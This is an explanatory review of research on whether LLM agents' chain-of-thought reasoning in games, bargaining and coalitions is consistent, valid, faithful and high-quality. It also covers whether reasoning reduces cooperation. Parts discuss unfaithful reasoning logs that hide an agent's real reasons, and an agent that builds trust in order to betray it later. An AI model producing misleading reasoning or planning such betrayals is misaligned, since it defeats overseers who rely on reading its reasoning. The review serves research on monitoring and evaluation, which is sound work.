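# Reliability of chain-of-thought reasoning in simulated agents that plan, negotiate or form coalitions

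## What is chain-of-thought reasoning in a simulated agent, and what would make it reliable?

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, basing each piece on all the text before it. Its chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Researchers turn a language model into a simulated agent by giving it a role, a goal and a set of permitted actions in an artificial setting. The model might play a seller haggling over a price, a state deciding whether to attack a neighbour, or a party looking for allies. The agent usually writes its reasoning where the other agents cannot see it, and the researchers keep the text.

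An agent's chain of thought may not explain why the agent acted as it did, even though it reads like an explanation. Its reliability depends on when the model wrote it, how the developer trained the model, and what the reader means by "reliable", which can refer to at least four different properties.

### How an agent takes a turn

In a small experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) play a repeated game in which two agents each choose, every period, to attack or do nothing. The game stops as soon as either agent attacks. At the start of each period, the experimenter's program sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the agent's name, the period number and a history, which is empty in the first period. The model returns an action, a message and its reasoning. Neither agent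 can see the other's action before choosing its own. The program then compares the two actions and either ends the game or builds the next prompt.

The agent's only memory is what the program puts into that next prompt. Chupilkin's agents were shown their own earlier actions, messages and reasoning, but never the other side's reasoning. In most versions of the game they did not see the other side's messages either, and could tell that nobody had attacked only because the game continued. One version added a public log, separate from the private ones, where both agents could read every message sent so far. In that version, an agent produces private reasoning, a public message and an action each turn, and no rule requires the three to be consistent.

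Other designs add steps between the prompt and the action. In *EpiAgent* (2026), an agent bases its choice on its private information, the history it has observed and its current belief about the other agents. The model first updates that belief, then plans the action. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) built simulated markets in which a buyer agent writes an estimate of the seller's hidden position before it writes the message the seller will read, and the seller does the same before replying. A separate program extracts the proposed contract from each message, and the two sides have a deal once they propose identical terms.

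### The games

Most of these settings come from game theory, which describes a situation by its players, their options and their payoffs, the numbers that measure what each outcome is worth to each player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Chupilkin's attack game ranks its four outcomes in the same order but gives no numbers, because an arbitrary scale might lead the models to do arithmetic.

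The public goods game creates the same tension in a group. In one version, four players hold 10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and splits it evenly. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 20. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15. Before choosing, players may promise one another to contribute. These promises are called cheap talk because they cost nothing to make and aren't binding.

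In bargaining, a party can also walk away. Its BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it gets if talks fail. A seller who can get 400 elsewhere has a BATNA of 400 and should not rationally accept less, as Zhu, Cui and colleagues note in *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built on business-school negotiation exercises. If the buyer would pay up to 520, any price between the two figures leaves both sides better off than no deal, and they have 120 to divide.

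A coalition is a group of agents that act together and share a result. If two firms earn 30 each alone and 90 as partners, they gain 30 by joining. They must split that gain, and a third firm may try to take one partner's place. Some experiments ask agents for a Nash-stable partition, which is a division into coalitions where no agent would leave its own coalition to join another or be alone.

### Reasoning before the choice, explanation after it

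Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked problems into the prompt, each with its steps written out before the answer, and the model imitated the pattern on new problems. This more than doubled the scores of the largest models of the day on a set of mathematical word problems. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

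Two of the control tests by Wei and colleagues bear on agents. When the prompt placed the reasoning after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning. When it asked for a row of dots instead of reasoning, the gain also disappeared. The benefit came from writing the steps in words before the answer. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as a window into the model's behaviour that suggests how it might have reached an answer, but said that fully explaining the underlying computation remained an open question.

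Prompting of this kind draws reasoning out of a model that was not specifically trained to reason at length. A reasoning model produces a long chain of thought without being asked to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. DeepSeek rewarded a first version, R1-Zero, for giving correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between set markers, but did not constrain what the reasoning contained. During training, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning grew longer, but it also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable and slightly lowered performance. Training of this sort favours whatever text leads to right answers, so it favours an accurate account of the model's reasons only to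 the extent that such an account helps the model answer correctly. A program could check R1-Zero's answers because the problems came from mathematics, programming and logic, but such a check is rarely possible in a negotiation.

Outsiders can now read less of this reasoning than they could in early 2025. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company releases only summaries of its models' raw reasoning, and its GPT-6.2 models reject requests to switch reasoning off. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which a different model writes the summary, several of the newest models cannot run without thinking, and some may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the reply. An experimenter using these models cannot compare play with and without reasoning simply by turning it off. If the agent's output has a field labelled "reasoning", the model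 wrote that field's text separately, after a chain of thought that the experimenter never sees.

An explanation written after a choice is another distinct kind of text, and an experiment can collect one unintentionally. Chupilkin's prompt puts the action first, the message second and the reasoning last in the requested response, although Chupilkin presents the logs as considerations that the agents wrote down immediately before choosing. A model that fills in the fields in that order chooses an action, such as attacking, before it writes any justification. GPT-5 may well have done hidden reasoning beforehand, in which case the logged text is a retelling of that reasoning. From the second period on, the program feeds the text back as history, so an explanation of one choice becomes an input to the next.

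### Four senses of "reliable"

For example, a seller has a best alternative to a deal (BATNA) worth 400, and a buyer will pay at most 520. The buyer opens at 300 and later offers 450. The seller can accept, ask for more or walk away.

*Consistency* means making the same choice when the same situation comes up again or is described in different words. The seller is inconsistent if it accepts 450 on one run and walks away on the next. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an identical prompt can produce both outcomes, and detecting this requires repeated runs. The seller has no reason to vary its choice between 450 and 400, but varying is useful in some games. A poker player who always bluffs with the same hands is easy to beat, so the equilibrium strategy in poker includes chance.

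A perfectly consistent seller can still fail on *validity*, which requires the stated decision to follow from the premises and rules the agent wrote down. Suppose it writes that an offer of 450 beats its alternative of 400, that it should take any price above its alternative, and that it therefore refuses. The conclusion contradicts the rule. If it had written instead of that rule that the buyer would probably go higher, asking for more would have been valid, so a checker has to look at the stated rule as well as the numbers. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of models playing poker, separates this step from a later one, in which the agent carries out its stated decision. A seller that writes "I refuse" and then submits an acceptance fails only at the later step. The study also examines how much the measured rate of such failures depends on how researchers elicit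 and extract the stated decision, since an extraction error can look like the agent's mistake.

*Faithfulness* is harder to see. Written reasoning is faithful if it reports the considerations that produced the choice. The seller might accept 450 because the opening figure of 300 made it look generous, while its reasoning mentions only the 400 available elsewhere. The argument is valid and the decision defensible, and rereading the reasoning would not reveal the omission. A researcher would have to change the opening figure and check whether the choice changes while the stated reasons stay the same.

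*Quality* is how close a choice comes to the best one available, judged by payoff or by comparison with a reference strategy. The seller might correctly note that 450 beats 400 and accept, never learning that the buyer would have agreed to 500. It then gains 50 of the 120 available (42%) when it could have gained 100 (83%). The researcher knows this because they set the buyer's limit. A much weaker test is whether agents avoid deals worse than walking away. In the negotiations that Zhu and colleagues ran, compliance was at or near 100% for most models and lowest for ERNIE-4.5, at 95.0%. In poker, researchers can derive a reasonable reference action for each decision from the player's chance of winning and the size of the pot. Open-ended negotiations and simulated societies mostly lack such a reference, so researchers have to assess quality there by outcomes or by somebody's judgement.

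Reasoning that is reliable in one sense may not be reliable in the others. A seller that refuses 450 every time is consistent, but ends up 50 worse off each time. A seller that misremembers its alternative as 480 and refuses 450 reasons validly from a false premise. One that writes "they opened so low that 450 feels generous" may be faithfully reporting a bad reason. Good results can also come from luck rather than good reasoning. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in correct answers, they found two that had reached the answer by coincidence.

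Experiments with agents find the same separations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes, small statistical tools that read information from a model's internal activity, in games where players lack some of the relevant facts. The probes recovered opponents' strategies significantly better than the models' own written estimates did, which is a gap in faithfulness. The models also made poor use of accurate beliefs when choosing actions, which is a failure of quality. The probe evidence is not conclusive, because a probe can extract information that the model was not using. But the second result does not rest on probes alone, because the models also acted poorly on the beliefs they had written down.

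*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) separately scores the soundness of the reasoning, its factual accuracy and its agreement with the action, each from 0 to 2, and reports a "knowing-doing gap". Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, did the scoring, and the researchers checked its scores on only 20 reasoning samples that they had prepared in a professional style.

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' reasoning, behaviour and communication across 24 games, again with a language model judging the reasoning. On the hardest games, the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale scored 94.0 out of 100 for reasoning, 78.2 for behaviour and 58.0 for communication, while human players scored 77.5, 80.7 and 84.7 respectively. Xie and colleagues state that the reasoning score measures the quality and coherence of the stated reasoning and does not establish whether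 that reasoning is faithful. In this literature, "consistency" often means agreement between reasoning and action, which is closer to validity than to making the same choice twice.

### Why researchers read the logs

One use of reasoning logs is to explain behaviour. When Chupilkin told the agents that the game would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in an attack, compared with 65% when the agents did not know the length. A possible reason, found in the logs, is that agents reasoned by backward induction. They argued that nothing deters an attack in the last period, so nothing protects peace in the period before it, and so on back to the start. Such arguments made up 27.3% of the reasoning entries in the known-length version and 1.2% in the original.

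The shift fits the theory, but the percentages are rough because Chupilkin sorted the entries by recurring phrases, and a game that lasts ten periods contributes ten times as many entries as one that ends at once. In the original version, the 28 peaceful games must account for about 560 of some 666 entries, so the most common logic, cooperation under an unknown horizon, comes largely from the agents that kept the peace. Chupilkin also warns against treating the logs as a transparent view of cognition. A researcher can explain a choice by its logged reasons only if those reasons are faithful.

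A log that leaves out the real cause of an agent's behavior can still help predict its next move if the same words regularly precede the same act. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that cooperates for several rounds in order to exploit the other side's trust later. Its payoffs and rate of cooperation would look good until the betrayal, but its reasoning might reveal the plan earlier. They argue that a mismatch between stated intent and action is worth flagging whether or not the explanation is faithful. For prediction, the most important properties are consistency and a reliable link between the stated decision and the act.

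Researchers also use agents as stand-ins for people or institutions. Chupilkin used 320 games to test ideas about war between states, such as the claim that a third power makes conflict more likely (attacks ended 81.3% of three-agent games). The games were cheaper and faster than any experiment with human subjects could be, but Chupilkin does not claim that real states would behave the same way. High quality can be a drawback in a stand-in. Many human sellers would settle for 450, so an agent that always held out for 500 would represent them badly. A good stand-in has to make the same mistakes as people, about as often, and an agent could be reliable in all four senses without doing so.

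## Does an agent that reasons choose the same way when asked again?

Reasoning usually makes a model's repeated choices more alike, but some models become no more consistent, and in some games reasoning makes their choices depend more on the wording. Researchers can test consistency in three separate ways, shown here with the earlier example of a seller who has an offer of 450 and can get 400 elsewhere. They can send the same prompt again. They can change only its surface, by renaming the seller "Party B", listing "walk away" before "accept", translating the prompt or changing the cover story. Or they can change the situation, for example by announcing that this is the last round. A new label shouldn't affect the seller's choice, but the seller should take account of a last round, because it can no longer hold out for a better offer.

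### Repeating the identical prompt

Psychologists measure test-retest reliability by giving people the same questionnaire twice and comparing the answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the idea to language models, whose answers vary because of random word sampling, rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic, and unannounced updates by the provider. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0 addresses only the first of these, so researchers still have to repeat the prompt. Caching can hide this variation, because a model appears perfectly consistent if the provider stores an answer and returns it for every identical prompt.

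*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 2026 models at different levels of reasoning effort, using dilemmas rather than games. In each of its 285 prompts, a person or animal at little risk and an object at greater risk need attention at the same moment. In one, a dog stands in five centimetres of water and an e-book reader has just fallen in beside it. The researchers sent each prompt four times at each effort setting and counted a model as consistent on a prompt if it never switched between the two options.

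| Model | Settings compared | Consistent across four runs | Responses putting the person or animal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none → max | 92.3% → 92.3% | 31.1% → 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off → max | 64.9% → 89.8% | 14.1% → 7.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | low → max | 62.5% → 81.8% | 17.5% → 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | low → max | 64.9% → 84.6% | 16.9% → 5.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | disabled → adaptive | 24.9% → 83.9% | 44.2% → 5.1% |
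| Claude Sonnet 5 | reduced → default | 88.4% → 85.3% | 7.1% → 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | off → on | 31.2% → 54.0% | 46.8% → 27.5% |
| dots3-note-prev | off → on | 29.8% → 61.4% | 32.0% → 18.1% |

Six of the eight models became more consistent, probably in part because their preferences changed. A model that picks the object 95% of the time can't vary much.

GPT-5.6 Sol was equally consistent without reasoning and at maximum effort, but its choices changed considerably. Without reasoning, it put the person or animal first at least once on 34.7% of the prompts. This included 27.0% on which it never chose the object and 7.7% on which it switched between options. At maximum effort, it again switched on 7.7% of the prompts, but it never put the person or animal first on the rest. Li and colleagues do not claim that saving the object is morally right, although their four human raters always chose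 it.

If an agent departs from its usual choice one time in ten, four runs will show no variation about two-thirds of the time. The problem is worse in games, because the other player's choices vary too. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten fairly small, freely downloadable models play one another in five one-round games, with 300 runs per pairing. The share of model pairs they could tell apart levelled off at around 150 runs, whereas about five repeats make scores on ordinary question-answering tests much more stable. If an agent makes a choice half the time, 150 runs are enough to estimate that rate to within about 8 percentage points, and ten runs only to within about 31.

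*ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that, even outside games, models' results over 30 runs overlap so much that comparing a single run of each can reverse their ranking. In simulated auctions and stock-ordering tasks, by contrast, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) reports correlations above 0.99 between three runs of each set-up, and on that basis gives results from the first run only. But correlation mainly compares the shape of two sequences, so two runs would correlate perfectly even if the agent's prices in one were always 20 higher than in the other.

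Matching pennies rewards unpredictable play. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose at random. When the prizes are unequal, each player's odds depend on the opponent's prizes, because randomising is meant to leave the opponent with no better reply. The models in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) instead made nearly the same choice every time, and that choice depended on their own prize and on which option the prompt listed first. Reasoning did not fix this. Showing the models their past choices led some of them to alternate or fill quotas, which an opponent can also learn to predict. With an external randomiser, they could follow odds set by the prompt, but some stopped using it as their own prize rose.

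### Changing only the surface

Older models could reverse their choices almost completely when the story changed. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) estimates cooperation rates from the charts of an earlier experiment. In a prisoner's dilemma described as a meeting between chief executives, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 runs. With the same payoffs and a story about friends seeking a compromise, it cooperated in about 296. GPT-3.5 was more robust by this measure, moving only from about 26 to 97. But it still played badly in a game where cooperating earns more whatever the other side does, cooperating in only 19% of the business runs. An agent can therefore pass a rewording test by largely ignoring the game.

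*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) tested the effect of chain of thought directly. The researchers wrote 40 versions of each of seven economic games and decision problems, changing the story and style but not the payoffs. Four models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) answered with and without a chain of thought. The researchers then used a model's choices under some of the wordings to fit a simple formula that predicts choices from payoffs, and tested it on a wording left out of the fit. They compared its predictions with those of a formula fitted to that wording alone. The gap between the two sets of predictions is measured on a scale from 0, where the wording makes no difference to the predictions, to 1.

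Chain of thought lowered the average gap modestly, from 0.373 to 0.326, but its effect went in opposite directions in different games. In games that the prompt presented as a table of payoffs, the gap fell from about 0.33 to 0.07. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing, the gap rose from about 0.44 to 0.53. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can focus a model on the payoffs or lead it to elaborate on whatever the story implies about fairness. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had gaps between 0.05 and 0.13, but the researchers tested it only on the three tasks where the other models also varied least. Those tasks did not include the ultimatum game or the other games about sharing and trust.

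Agents' choices also vary with the language of the game. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) ran ten-round games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, with native speakers correcting the translations. Four models available in early 2025 (Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of GPT-4) made a total of 72,000 decisions. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, agents cooperated most in French, whichever model they used. In the prisoner's dilemma, penalties were generally lower in English, which suggests more mutual cooperation.

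Changing the cover story made less difference. Buscemi and colleagues rewrote the dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, with starvation in place of numerical penalties, and cooperation stayed high. When asked, the models identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma, so their consistency may come from recognising a famous game. FAIRGAME's variability scores are hard to use for anything beyond ranking the four models, because each is a fraction of the highest score. The published formula for variation between repeated runs also takes the variance over all the results, which mixes repeats with changes of language and assigned personality. The experiment repeated each game only ten times.

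In more recent models, the effects of rewording look smaller but have not vanished. Li and colleagues had another model paraphrase their dilemmas, and the rate at which DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 put the person or animal first changed by 3 points or less, which is within the range of chance. These are averages, so choices on individual prompts could still have changed in both directions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios. Across 14 models, choices then matched the Nash equilibrium 7.7 points more often in two games of conflict, and models made the choice with the best total outcome 10.6 points less often. Shuffling the order of the options lowered the scores of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 3 to 6 points. Small changes can also alter the reasoning. When *Failure to Mix* (2025) gave models a nearly identical restatement of matching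 pennies, they mostly stopped looking for the equilibrium, tried to guess what the other player was thinking, and chose erratically.

### Voting over several runs

Researchers often reduce random variation with self-consistency voting, in which they run the same prompt several times and take the most frequent answer. If a model gives its usual answer 80% of the time and the runs are independent, a majority of three runs gives that answer 89.6% of the time. This is the chance that all three runs agree on it (0.8³ = 51.2%) plus the chance that exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%). A majority of five gives it 94.2% of the time. The gain is smaller when the model is closer to undecided. If it gives its usual answer 60% of the time, voting raises that to 64.8% with three runs and 68.3% with five.

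Voting favors a model's usual answer, even if that answer is bad. If a model picks the first option in the list 80% of the time, a majority vote of five responses picks it 94% of the time. On the few prompts where GPT-5.6 Sol didn't always choose the object at maximum reasoning effort, it chose otherwise in an average of about 1.3 responses out of four, so voting would remove most of these departures. Without reasoning, it never chose the object on 27% of the prompts, and voting would not change those results.

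More reasoning does not reliably remove such biases either. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) sampled 40 answers per question from Claude Opus 5 at each effort level. Raising the effort did not reduce the model's tendency to choose an option by its position in the list. This was a weak test of reasoning, though, because the model wrote visible reasoning on only 21.8% of prompts even at the highest level. Researchers often try to cancel a position bias by swapping the options in half the runs, but a model that always picks the first option then appears evenly split between two answers, although it has expressed no preference for either. A bias towards particular action letters may be easier to reduce. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that this bias largely faded when the prompt stated the model's beliefs about its opponent.

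Majority voting also hurts when an agent should randomise. If the right strategy is to play heads 80% of the time, an agent that takes the majority of five samples will play heads 94% of the time, and an opponent who notices can exploit the difference.

### Changing the opponent or the horizon

Theory can sometimes specify when an agent's choice should change with the situation. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0). Each match had a known probability of ending after every round. Against an opponent who answers one defection by defecting forever, constant cooperation earns an expected 3/(1 − q), where q is the chance that the match continues, and constant defection earns 5 + q/(1 − q). Cooperation is therefore better only if q is above one half.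 With a 10% chance of ending, cooperation earns 30 and defection 14. With a 25% chance, cooperation earns 12 and defection 8. With a 75% chance, cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3.

Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly stopped cooperating at roughly the right point. It cooperated in 85.2% of its moves when the game had a 10% chance of ending, 76.8% at 25% and 2.2% at 75%. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 87.6%, 87.1% and 95.7% of its moves under the same conditions, so it cooperated most when cooperation was least rewarding. The tournament gave more copies to strategies that scored above average, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of five phases, although its average score per move was only slightly lower than Gemini's (2.171 against 2.207).

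Payne and Alloui-Cros summarize each model's style as a "strategic fingerprint", the probability that it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. When Gemini had cooperated and its opponent had defected, it cooperated again only 3.4% of the time in the 10% tournament, compared with 15.5% for GPT-4o mini. In a later tournament with three models, the figures were 9.1% for Gemini, 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 62.6% for Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini was the least forgiving under every condition. The sample is large, with 31,949 decisions and a written rationale for each, but the researchers ran each tournament only once. Some of the probabilities are also based on very few moves, and GPT-4o mini's forgiveness figure in the 75% tournament appears to come from six decisions.

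Payne and Alloui-Cros take these styles, together with the rationales, as evidence that the models reason strategically. A stable style alone doesn't show this. The same tournaments included simple programs such as Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move and so has a perfectly stable style without any reasoning. A model can likewise carry a disposition from its training into every game and write a plausible justification each time. In one rationale, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end, then cooperated to build trust for later rounds. A mistake by Gemini is better evidence of reasoning. In one of its rare cooperative moves under the same 75% condition, it calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, when the true figure is 1.33, and its choice fitted the wrong number.

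An agent can choose consistently and still score worse than others. Mammadli and colleagues found that three Granite 4.1 models were all highly consistent in the game of chicken, where the worst result comes when both players dare. The 8B model dared in 96% of rounds and scored 69.6 out of 100, while the 3B and 30B models never dared and scored about 87.

In other experiments, agents responded to the horizon, but not as they would if they were calculating from it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), cooperation depended on whether the prompt described a finite or an indefinite game, yet agents did not defect in a round marked as the last. The study attributes this to a learned association with the description of the game. Buscemi and colleagues found that pairs with at least one "cooperative" agent incurred lower penalties when they knew the number of rounds.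 Backward induction predicts the reverse, which is what happened in Chupilkin's attack game.

More reasoning can make an agent switch more sharply between choices. The prompts in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave Gemini a score for how similar the other player was. Under the study's model of the game, the agent should defect below 50% similarity and cooperate above it. Gemini broadly did so at all four effort levels, but the switch was gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort. Long reasoning can also undo a correct judgement. Across 250 repeated games, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that when the opponent was hard to read, the model spent about half of its reasoning reciting the history and backtracking, and sometimes then abandoned a correct belief about the opponent.

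### From one round to the next

An agent sees a new history each round of a game, so it can reasonably change its action sometimes. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested whether agents play more steadily when they exchange one-sentence messages before each action, in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, in four ten-round games with six cover stories each. They ran 19,200 pairs of agents, half of them with messages. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

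The first of those numbers is too high for random play, because an agent that chooses one action with a fixed probability p, independently each round, switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. Most of the switching came from Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents changed their action every round, even in games where one action was always better. Messages reduced switching by 83.2 percentage points in Qwen and 73.5 in Granite, but by only 14.5 in Gemma 2 9B and 8.3 in Falcon 3 7B. With messages, agents switched significantly less in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and more in five, all of which used stories about social or team settings.

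The content of the messages explains only part of the effect. When Lorè and colleagues replayed fixed histories to Qwen, a real message from the partner lowered its expected switching by 12.9 points, and unrelated filler text lowered it by 7.4. They suggest, but did not test, that the alternation might come from a tendency to avoid repeating the last action written in the prompt. Steadier play in this experiment also brought higher payoffs, which rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round as more pairs settled into mutual cooperation. Whether messages would help larger models or reasoning models as much remains untested. Some instability persists when models reason in words. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), where players adjusted their guesses after feedback, chain of thought often improved the results, but most groups of models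 remained less stable than groups of people.

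## Does reasoning before acting make agents less cooperative?

Reasoning made several models from 2024 and early 2025 much less cooperative. In later experiments, turning a model's extra reasoning on or off made little difference, and some recent models defected either way. The agent's goal, the expected length of the game and how the developer trained the model seem to affect cooperation at least as much as reasoning does.

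### The case that it does

In a 2012 experiment, people who decided quickly in a public goods game cooperated more than those who took longer, although psychologists still debate why. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether language models follow the same pattern. They had GPT-4o play a single round of the four-player game described earlier, with 100 points to keep or contribute. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96% of trials. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the cooperation rate was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

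This is fairly direct evidence, because the same model played the same game with and without the reasoning steps. The prompt didn't give GPT-4o a goal, but in one run the last step the model listed was to ensure its self-interest. Reasoning may have lowered cooperation partly by leading the model to adopt a goal that the prompt hadn't specified.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models in one-round games, with 100 trials each.

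| Without → with reasoning | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The two large drops are in pairs of separately trained models, so they could come from differences in training as well as from reasoning. The Claude pair is one model with reasoning switched on or off, and its cooperation hardly changed. DeepSeek V3 was already defecting in nearly every prisoner's dilemma without reasoning. But when Claude could choose how much of 100 points to give a partner, its average gift fell from 41 without reasoning to 32 with it.

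The researchers also mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds, without saying how many rounds there would be. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. These totals appear to count only what each group gained beyond what it would have had if every member had kept everything, a gain of at most 4,000 points. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, until the group's overall cooperation rate settled below 50%.

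In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined one of two institutions and chose how many of its 20 tokens to put into that institution's pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it among the members. Members of the sanctioning institution could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token of reward added one to the recipient's payoff, and each token of punishment removed three. Each agent would end the round with 52 tokens if everyone joined this institution and contributed fully, and with 40 if nobody contributed.

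The four models without built-in reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. None of their agents free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens and free-rode 69.3% of the time, while o1-preview contributed 9.2 and free-rode 51.4% of the time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama agents chose the sanctioning institution in at least 97% of rounds, compared with 28% for o1-mini.

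The results for one reasoning model, o3-mini, are mixed. The researchers ran it at three levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. Free-riding fell from 7.2% to zero, then rose to 29.5%. The trend is uncertain because the figures for the highest level come from a single run, as do those for o1-preview. At the highest level, agents earned only 37.0 tokens per round, less than if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains the low earnings, because these agents punished more often, relative to rewarding, than any other model did. The human players in the experiment that inspired this one punished even more often.

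Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' written justifications by type of argument. Agents whose groups became more cooperative over time used cooperative arguments 63.4 percentage points more often than agents whose groups drifted towards defection. They were also 38.4 points more likely to write about influencing the game, for example through rewards. Agents in the groups that drifted towards defection more often appealed to the Nash equilibrium (by 32.3 points), the benefits of free-riding (28.2) and keeping things simple (26.9). Since o1-mini was the main example of this drift, the differences may largely reflect that one model. They show which arguments accompany cooperation, but the researchers did not test whether changing the arguments would change the agents' contributions.

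### Later comparisons

Several 2026 experiments found that reasoning before acting did not generally reduce cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models across 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. In those ten games, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 cooperated in 36.6% of its moves, compared with 31.0% for V3. With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 28.5% to 26.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 39.8% to 39.3%.

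R1's higher cooperation rate came from its response to defection. It cooperated much more often than V3 after an opponent defected (22.8% against 8.8%), which made it more forgiving but also easier to exploit. After an opponent cooperated, it cooperated slightly less often than V3 (50.7% against 54.8%).

The models labelled as non-thinking in Affonso's data also wrote visible text while deciding, so these pairs compare more reasoning with less, not with none. Affonso also puts GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano in the non-thinking group, which is doubtful because GPT-5 models reason by default. These two models had the lowest cooperation rates, at 6.3% and 1.5%.

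A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than whether it reasoned before acting. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 71.5%, and the other large Anthropic models were within three percentage points of it. Cooperation fell from one generation to the next in OpenAI's small models and rose in Google's Flash models. The exact gap between the highest and lowest rates means little, though, because the largest models played only scripted opponents, while the smaller ones also played one another.

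In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four one-round dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time, which left little cooperation for reasoning to reduce. Gemini did so whether its reasoning was on or off. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the models, cooperated more often, about 20% of the time in the public goods game and about half the time in the others.

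The comparison is cleanest for Gemini, because the version without reasoning had to return only a decision. But that version already defected nearly every time, so its cooperation had little room to fall further. The instruction to maximise points may explain much of the difference from the 2025 results, in which the prompts set no such goal. GPT-4o had cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues also asked it for a chain of thought, so either that request or the instruction to maximise points could have lowered the rate. Another explanation, which they suggest but did not test, is that developers may now train even their non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced.

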